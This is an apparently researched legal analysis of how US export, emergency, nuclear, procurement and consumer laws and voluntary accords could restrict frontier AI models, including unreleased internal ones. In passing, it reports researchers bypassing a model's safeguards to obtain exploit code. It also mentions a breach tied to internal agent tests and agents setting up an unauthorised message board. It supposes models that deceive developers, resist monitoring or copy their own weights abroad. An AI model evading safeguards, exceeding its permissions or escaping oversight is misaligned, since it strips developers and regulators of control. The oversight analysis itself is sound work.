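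Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

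The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic maintained that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit.

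At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the Mythos or Fable models, including deemed exports, to any destination and to any "foreign person" wherever located, as quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no specific reason for the restrictions.

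He cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in countries such as China and Russia.

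The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, lists "foreign national Anthropic employees" among the people it had to cut off. Mayer Brown describes the letter the same way, and Commerce later exempted these employees by name, which it would not have needed to do if the order had never covered them.

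Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for all users in every region. Older Claude models stayed available. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

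The order did not require a worldwide shutdown. Americans, including those who worked at Anthropic, could lawfully have kept using both models. In its statement, the company wrote about customers and users but did not say whether its American staff had stopped using the models.

### How Commerce withdrew the order

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and co-founder Tom Brown later joined the talks with Lutnick. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

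Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5. This would make little sense if Commerce had been worried about what these employees might do with the model. It suggests that Commerce was mainly thinking about customers and that the order covered staff because of how it was worded.

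On 30 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports (Baran, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick gave three commitments by Anthropic as grounds for the withdrawal, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal.

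Anthropic published more detail about its side of the agreement. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

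These promises are mostly about products. Anthropic offered early access so that officials could test a model "before broad release". The offer does not clearly cover a model like the "Model 2" it described in August, which it had no plans to release.

### The pressure on OpenAI

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown, which does not name the developer, reports that the developer limited the release at the government's request and called this a "short-term step". No public report describes an export-control letter to OpenAI.

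In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the restricted models of both companies. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June, provides only for voluntary testing before release. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best products in an evening may comply without receiving a letter of its own.

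All of this pressure concerned access by outsiders. On 27 June, the day after OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to approved partners, its staff saw no need to stop the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. The government's arrangement with OpenAI is not known to have required them to stop.

### A developer with 100 researchers

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has 100 researchers who all use an unreleased model on American servers. Sixty are US citizens and 40 are foreign nationals. Ten of the 40 hold green cards, and the law counts them as US persons, so the company has 70 US persons and 30 foreign persons. Suppose also that Commerce sends the company a letter with the same terms as the one to Anthropic.

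The effect depends on whether a court counts using a model as an export, or only receiving its weights. The table applies to a company that has no licences.

| Activity | If only the weights are controlled | If all access is controlled, as in the June order |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 open or copy the weights | Stops | Stops |
| The 30 send prompts through an internal tool | Continues | Stops |
| The company copies the weights to a data centre abroad | Stops | Stops |
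| The 70 use the model in any way | Continues | Continues |
| Agents started by the 70 write code and run experiments | Continues | Continues |
| The model produces training data for its successor | Continues | Continues |
| Saved copies of the model in the United States | Remain | Remain |

On the broader reading, the company would have to restrict more than access through its chat window. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a foreign employee can also reach a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool or an autonomous agent that passes requests to it. If a program sends all new code to the model for review, the company would have to send the 30 researchers' code to another model.

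It is less clear whether the 30 could read what the model produces for their colleagues. Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks, could themselves count as controlled technology. Most experimental code would not, and Lutnick restricted the models in his letter without mentioning individual outputs, so the 30 could probably keep working with most of the results.

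In June, Anthropic responded to an export control letter by switching its models off worldwide, because it could not sort a vast number of customers by nationality. The letter led to a full shutdown only because the models were public products. If the same letter applied to an internal-only model and barred 30 of the developer's 100 researchers, the developer could check who holds which visa and change the permissions on those 30 accounts.

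Losing those 30 could still hurt the developer, and not always in a way that serves the government's purpose. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The developer could apply for licences for them, but while it waited for an answer it might give more of their work to the model, leaving fewer people to supervise a system that officials already considered dangerous.

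### Dangers that do not involve a foreign recipient

A licence requirement depends on who receives the technology, not on how the model behaves. US persons may run a model that deceives its developer or resists monitoring, but a Canadian colleague would need a licence to ask the same model to summarise a paper. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* describes the June order as a contested safety intervention "carried out through the wrong instrument", and says it most likely covered foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

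The Hugging Face breach would have been hard to prevent by restricting foreign staff's access to IM1, OpenAI's internal model. If OpenAI had barred those staff from the model in June, American staff could have run the same tests.

If an agent instead copied its own weights to a server in another country, that would look much more like an export. The Commerce Department could argue that the developer was responsible for a transmission from its own systems. The developer could reply that it had sent nothing and was the victim of a security failure.

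Commerce would also need a factual basis for a letter about an internal-only model. Kessler testified that the June order rested on "the risks of the dissemination of the model", and section 744.22(b) requires a risk involving foreign military intelligence. A model that only a few employees use is not being disseminated. Commerce could argue that a foreign government might steal the weights or recruit a member of staff, which is a reasonable fear if the model is unusually good at hacking. It would have more trouble using the provision against a model whose only known problem is that its developer cannot control it.

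Even a lawful and well-founded licence requirement would only forbid certain transfers without permission. It would not oblige a developer to delete weights, pause training or let officials check what the model is doing. Lutnick's letter also named two specific models, so a developer could argue that it was free to share a new, internally trained model with foreign staff until Commerce sent another letter.

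### Objections to the order, and how far they apply inside a company

No court has decided whether the June order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

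The main dispute is whether using a model remotely is an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

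According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce will probably reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay points out that programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the machine-readable version of a program, yet the deemed-export rule leaves object code out. If handing over object code is not a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a release.

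This objection is weaker for a developer's engineers who handle the weights than for customers, because those engineers receive the technology itself. Staff who only send prompts are in the same position as customers. If eight of the 30 foreign persons in the example work directly with the weights, a court could uphold the order for those eight and strike it down for the other 22.

Critics also question whether a model counts as "technology" under the export rules. Technology must be necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter does not identify one. The government could answer that the other items are tools for cyberattacks, and that the model supplies the information needed to make them. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least "facially plausible", but thinks it is far from clear that the framework covers every use of a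 model.

The worldwide scope is harder to defend, because Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries and Commerce applied it to every foreign person everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement this broad. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the government's case that a fast and sweeping suspension prevents the harm first and leaves the technical argument for later. That may justify a few days of caution, but it does not explain how restricting a Canadian engineer at Anthropic relates to Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

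Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not need one. His answer covers the letters in general and does not clearly settle whether Commerce may skip the separate steps for emerging technologies when it relies on section 4817.

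The free-speech objection goes back to the 1990s, when the digital-rights group EFF challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that the First Amendment protects code as speech. The export rules reflect similar values by exempting widely available software, and the Harvard Law Review essay describes this exemption as a plausible defence for Anthropic. A developer that keeps its model secret could hardly use that defence. The government could also argue that limiting access to a tool censors nobody if the developer is not trying to publish it. Foreign researchers might have a better speech claim than the developer if Commerce went further and treated a colleague's explanation of how the model works as a release of technology, because the order would then restrict scientific conversation.

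## Other US federal powers and voluntary agreements

The export order of June 2026 applied only because some of the people using the models were foreign. A federal official would need another power to stop a developer's American staff from running an internal model, and Congress has not created one specifically for AI. The nearest candidates are older statutes on defence production, foreign emergencies and nuclear secrets. The government can also refuse to buy from a company, and it has obtained a growing number of voluntary promises.

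### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry towards military needs. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles expire in 1953, including the one that allowed the government to requisition property, so the government cannot use the Act to seize a model's weights. Of the three remaining titles, Title I lets the president put defence contracts ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III pays for production capacity. Title VII includes a power to demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Any of these titles can apply to a company that has not sold or released anything.

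President Biden used the information power on AI developers in October 2023. He ordered them to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Developers had to report when they were training a model or planning to, so the order covered models that would never leave the company. Critics objected that a law about production was a poor basis for regulating software safety. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a later president could revive it without new legislation as long as the Act is in force.

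In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act for nearly the opposite purpose. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement on 26 February that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the Act to make the company drop these safeguards. He pointed out that the Pentagon was also threatening to label Anthropic a security risk, and so was treating Claude as both dangerous and indispensable. The Pentagon went ahead only with the label. If it had invoked the Act, a court would have had to decide whether "priority" for a defence contract includes the power to make a company change its product, but the threat at least fits the Act's purpose of getting more out of industry.

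An order to stop using a model fits the Defense Production Act much less well. The best basis is the power to allocate. Under its regulations, the Commerce Department can issue an allocation directive ordering a company to refrain from an activity or stop using particular facilities. Commerce could in theory direct a data centre to move computing capacity from an internal research model to a defence project. But the regulations reserve allocation for shortages that priority orders cannot solve. AI computing is scarce, so Commerce might be able to show a shortage. If its real aim was to switch off a dangerous model, the developer would call the shortage a pretext, and it could comply by running the model on other servers. The Act also does not mention deletion.

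Presidents have stretched the Act before. In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) criticises administrations of both parties for turning the Act into a general tool of economic intervention by defining national defence ever more broadly.

It is also unclear how long the powers will last. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of the Act, and a House bill would add five years. The administration announced in late October that it would use the Act to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, so it evidently considered the Act available. Congress may have extended the Act in early September's stopgap funding law. That law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, runs until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's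 *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has let the Defense Production Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. During such a lapse, a developer could probably ignore a new order.

A permanent part of the Act lets the president block or unwind foreign investments that threaten national security, after a review by CFIUS, an interagency committee. An unreleased model could be a reason to block a foreign purchase of the company that built it. The power does not apply to a company with no foreign investment.

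### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most US sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then block or prohibit the holding, use or transfer of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

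The words "holding" and "use" describe internal deployment better than most terms in product law, because a company holds and uses a model that it never sells. The two foreign conditions are harder to meet. A model that escapes its developer's control in San Francisco is a domestic threat, so the government would have to argue that the danger comes from what a foreign state would do with stolen weights, or from foreign attackers who are already trying to steal them.

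The property condition might be easier to meet. Foreign investors, including sovereign wealth funds, own stakes in the leading developers, and the Treasury Department defines an "interest" in property very broadly. A developer would reply that a shareholder owns part of the company but has no interest in any particular file on its servers. Courts have often deferred to the executive on this question in sanctions cases, but mostly when the government had accused the people or organisations involved of ties to terrorism or hostile states. A minority investor from a friendly country is a much weaker basis for meeting the condition. Courts have also become less willing to read the statute broadly, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorise tariffs.

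An exemption in IEEPA stops the president from regulating the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, apart from items under certain other export controls. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights, or at least the text and code a model produces, are also information. But the exemption protects imports and exports, so while it would help a developer that wanted to send a model's output to its London office, it would do little for one whose staff use the model entirely inside the United States.

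If the government overcame these obstacles, it could order the company to stop using the model and keep the weights frozen. Deletion would be harder to justify, because the Act mainly gives the president power to block property and allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States. Presidents have used the Act on matters related to AI, notably when Biden restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies in 2023. No president is publicly known to have used it to stop an American developer from running its own model.

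### Nuclear secrecy

Unlike any other US law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes some information classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, which lawyers call being "born secret". The Act calls this information "Restricted Data" and defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of the special materials they need, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the data or where.

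An internal model could therefore create Restricted Data by working out a weapon design from public physics, even if nothing left the company. It is less clear whether the weights themselves would be Restricted Data. One view is that a file contains a weapon design if anybody can extract the design from it. The other is that the weights resemble a trained physicist, who could also produce a design but is not a classified document. No court has decided the question.

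The Act's main criminal provisions forbid communicating or acquiring Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or at least with reason to believe that the data will have that effect. Routine testing by a developer's safety team would not normally meet this standard. The more useful provision lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction against someone about to violate the Act. In 1979 the government won such an order against *The Progressive*, a magazine planning to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on whether it can own a secret that a private person worked out alone.

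A court could use the same provision to restrict who may query an internal model or copy its weights. The free-speech objection would be weaker than in 1979, because the developer would not be trying to publish anything. An order to delete the weights would be hard to defend if the developer could retrain the model to remove the knowledge or lock the files in secure storage. In practice the government has cooperated with developers on this risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear knowledge since 2024, and the two built a filter for dangerous conversations. The secrecy rules cover only nuclear matters, so they would not apply to a model that breaks into other companies' servers unless it takes nuclear data.

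### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

The label the Pentagon chose for Anthropic in February has led to the most important court rulings so far on federal power over an AI developer. The label concerns what the government and its contractors buy.

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). After Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under both section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses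 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The administration's first version went much further. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a ban on all defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military". This ban could have affected internal models more than any other measure in the dispute, because Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which are both defence contractors. If they had cut Anthropic off, it might have had too few servers to train or run any model, released or not.

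In court, the Justice Department retreated from that position. It told the judge that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the section 3252 designation would not stop them from using Claude as a tool to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin called the administrative record "slim" and ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its criticism.

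The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other statute, FASCSA, upholding the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. FASCSA covers the risk that somebody will "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority held that motive is irrelevant and that "manipulate" can mean to arrange or control skilfully. Anthropic decides how each new version of Claude behaves, so it could in principle train the next one to refuse a military task. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, finding this reading far too broad. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain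 risk*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favored the executive. For now, the FASCSA label remains in effect, but the section 3252 label does not.

Even the broad reading gives the Pentagon no power over what a company runs on its own servers. The statute applies when a product is used in the Pentagon's systems or in its contractors' work for it, and an internal-only model is normally used in neither. The ruling could matter indirectly if an unreleased model wrote the code or training data for a version that the military buys. The Pentagon might then call the developer's reliance on that model a supply-chain risk and refuse the product. The developer would lose a customer but could keep using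 the model, and the statute would not authorize an order to delete it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models sets up a process in three stages, according to the text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified set of tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
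2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the president could not have imposed such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it.

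A model that its developer never plans to release could enter the process at the first stage, because developers may ask the government to assess models "under development" and this part of the order has no condition about release. The second stage's 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so they cannot be set without a release date. A developer could still offer access to an internal-only model, and the government could accept, but the order gives the government no right to ask for access. The third stage does not apply to a model without partners.

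The tests also measure only cyber abilities. An internal model that automated most of a company's AI research but was mediocre at hacking might never count as covered. The government finalised the detailed framework in early August but has not published it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers. It may therefore contain rules on internal models that the order lacks, though these would still be voluntary.

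In May the Commerce Department announced separate agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The stated concern was again security problems in models before they reach the market.

### Whether the voluntary system has become licensing

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that developers now need government permission in practice. It cites the June export order, OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given that model the "green light" for a broad launch. It concludes that a programme is not really voluntary once companies have seen what happened to a competitor.

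It describes this as contradicting section 3(c). Strictly, it does not, because the section limits only what the order authorises, and Commerce acted under export law. The criticism is still fair politically, since a company deciding whether to cooperate will consider everything the government might do to it.

The argument also has support from elsewhere on the political spectrum. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June and added that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to get approval. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI went along with the process but said it should not become the "long-term default". The hightechir newsletter's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that developers must take part to learn whether the classified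 tests cover their model, but that the framework could become irrelevant if nothing forces companies to use it.

The evidence supports the claim about licensing for the two companies that released the strongest models last summer. But as far as is publicly known, they needed permission only for release. If that permission is slow and unpredictable while internal use needs none, companies have a reason to keep their best models internal. By November, staff at both companies were reportedly debating whether to do so, though because of fears about safety.

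### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Later accounts name SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is part of SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

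The original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

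These commitments suit internal models better than the executive order does, because none of them is tied to a release. A safety team that monitored only public products would miss the models most likely to cause another breach like the one at Hugging Face. But the deadlines do not mention internal models, so a company could read them as covering only released ones. They also require the company only to hire an auditor, and set no deadline for the auditor's work. They do not specify what the auditor may inspect, whether it can publish its findings, or what happens if it finds that a model is unsafe.

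The administration was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would require either new legislation or authority under an existing statute, and the statutes discussed above provide little such authority.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the six companies have gone further and let outside evaluators work inside them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, would have access similar to an employee's. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and two groups that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire.

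| Who checks | What they can see | What they can publish | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Covered models that a developer offers before release to partners | The tests are classified; agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers | None in the order |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Not specified in the deadlines | Not specified in the deadlines | None in the deadlines |
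| METR at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Its own reports; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | None announced |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More limited than METR's rights | None announced |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | What each agreed scope covers | Their own reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | None announced |

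METR's position at Anthropic is the most promising for internal-only models. Someone with an employee's access can notice a model that the company has never mentioned in public, whereas a government tester has to wait for the company to offer it. An evaluator inside OpenAI with a right to publish might also have shortened the three months before the public learned of the agents' unauthorised message board there, provided that the agreed scope covered the experiment.

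Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work permanently inside large banks. The two have similar access, but bank examiners work for government agencies that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and the bank cannot remove them. METR is there by agreement, and no one with legal power over the model backs it. Its main sanction is publicity. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois probably do not cover evaluators employed by another organization.

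### What happens if a company breaks its promise

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the Accord "nonbinding". Neither the government nor the public can sue a company for breaking the Accord if it has not hired an auditor by January. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no enforceable rights for anyone against the government, so a developer could not use it to demand a test or an approval.

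Other laws can make a voluntary promise enforceable. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework that METR will review every internal model before staff use it widely, and then skips a review, the attorney general can seek a penalty. A company that makes the same promise only in a blog post avoids that risk, but the Federal Trade Commission could act if the statement is false. Listed companies such as Meta and Nvidia could also face claims from investors they misled.

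The agreements with evaluators such as METR are probably contracts, so METR could in principle sue a company that withdrew access early. It would be unlikely to win more than the access it was owed or some compensation. A judge would have no reason to order a model switched off because a company broke a contract about inspection.

Anthropic's June promises to the Commerce Department are backed by the most serious threat, because Lutnick reserved the right to restore the export order if the company broke them. But the restored order would restrict only foreign users and staff, no matter which promise the company broke.

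## Orders to delete or stop a model under consumer, data, copyright and computer-crime law

A developer can break consumer, data-protection, copyright or computer-crime law without releasing anything, because many violations happen while it trains a model or runs it on its own servers. Some of these older laws support an order to destroy a model that came from unlawful conduct. Article 93 of the EU AI Act does not mention deletion, and US state AI laws do not provide for it. But most of the older laws concern how a company obtained its data or what it told the public, so an authority's power to have a model deleted may not depend on how dangerous the model is.

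### The FTC's deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce". Conduct inside a company can affect commerce, so the FTC does not have to show that anyone bought or used the model.

The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, and the FTC ordered it to delete any algorithms or equations that originated "in whole or in part" from that data. The reasoning, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, is that a model is a product of its training data, so a company that deletes only the data keeps much of what it gained.

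No statute gives the FTC this remedy in so many words. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner at the time, derived it from the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", in a passage that Mintz quotes. The main orders are these:

| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy | How the order came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceptive collection of Facebook data | The data and algorithms derived from it | FTC decision that the company did not contest |
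| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos from deactivated accounts | The photos and any models developed with them | Settlement |
| WW and its Kurbo app, 2022 | Collecting children's data without parental consent | The data and algorithms derived from it | Settlement |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Violating the privacy of schoolchildren | Models and algorithms developed with the data | Settlement |
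| Amazon's Ring, 2023 | Unlawful review of customers' home videos | Data products, including algorithms, derived from the videos | Settlement |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition that wrongly identified shoppers as likely thieves | The images and algorithms developed with them | Settlement |

Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy and never answered the complaint, so the FTC decided the case against it without opposition. Mintz calls that order a settlement too, but only the company's former chief executive and the developer of its data-collecting app settled. None of the six companies forced a court to rule on whether the FTC can order a company to destroy a model. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel note that the FTC can often get remedies in a settlement that a court might not grant. A frontier developer would have far more to lose than the company behind a photo app, so it would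 have good reason to be the first to litigate.

These orders are worded broadly enough to cover internal models. Everalbum had 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawfully collected data, whether or not it had released the model. Read literally, the same wording would require a frontier developer to delete a huge model trained on billions of lawful documents and a few thousand unlawful recordings. It might also cover a successor trained on that model's output. A court could well find deletion disproportionate in such cases, particularly if the developer offered to retrain the model without the recordings.

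The Rite Aid settlement is the closest to a power over use. The pharmacy chain ran its face-recognition system in its own shops and did not sell it. The FTC considered this use unfair because Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to protect shoppers from false matches. The settlement required the company to delete algorithms and to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. A company can therefore lose the right to use an AI system that it has never supplied to anyone, although Rite Aid's system was used on the public.

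The FTC has since become less inclined to seek deletion. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that deletion was common in privacy settlements under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency until January 2025. In 2026 the FTC settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over allegedly deceptive handling of data. The settlement bars further misrepresentations but does not require the companies to delete any data. Commissioner Mark Meador said on the same day that all options remained open but that a remedy had to "actually solve the problem".

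### Could a false safety claim lead to a deletion order?

The FTC can treat a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Suppose a developer tells customers that its internal agents cannot reach the internet, while its staff know that some have. The claim might well matter to a company that entrusts its code to the developer, but it might not matter to someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals. The developer could also argue that a research model has nothing to do with the product the customer bought.

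Even if the FTC proved deception, deletion would be a poor remedy. In the data cases, the unlawful conduct produced the model, but a developer that lies about a finished model would have had the same model if it had told the truth. An order that fit the violation would require the developer to stop making the claim and perhaps correct it. The FTC did roughly this in December 2024, when it settled with IntelliVision over allegedly false claims about the accuracy and fairness of its face-recognition software. The company had to stop making unsupported claims but could keep the software.

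The answer changes if the false claim helped the developer obtain training data. For example, users might agree to share their conversations because the company promised to train only models that outside experts had tested. If the company then trained an untested internal model on those conversations, the FTC could argue that the model came from the deception, and the case would resemble Everalbum's.

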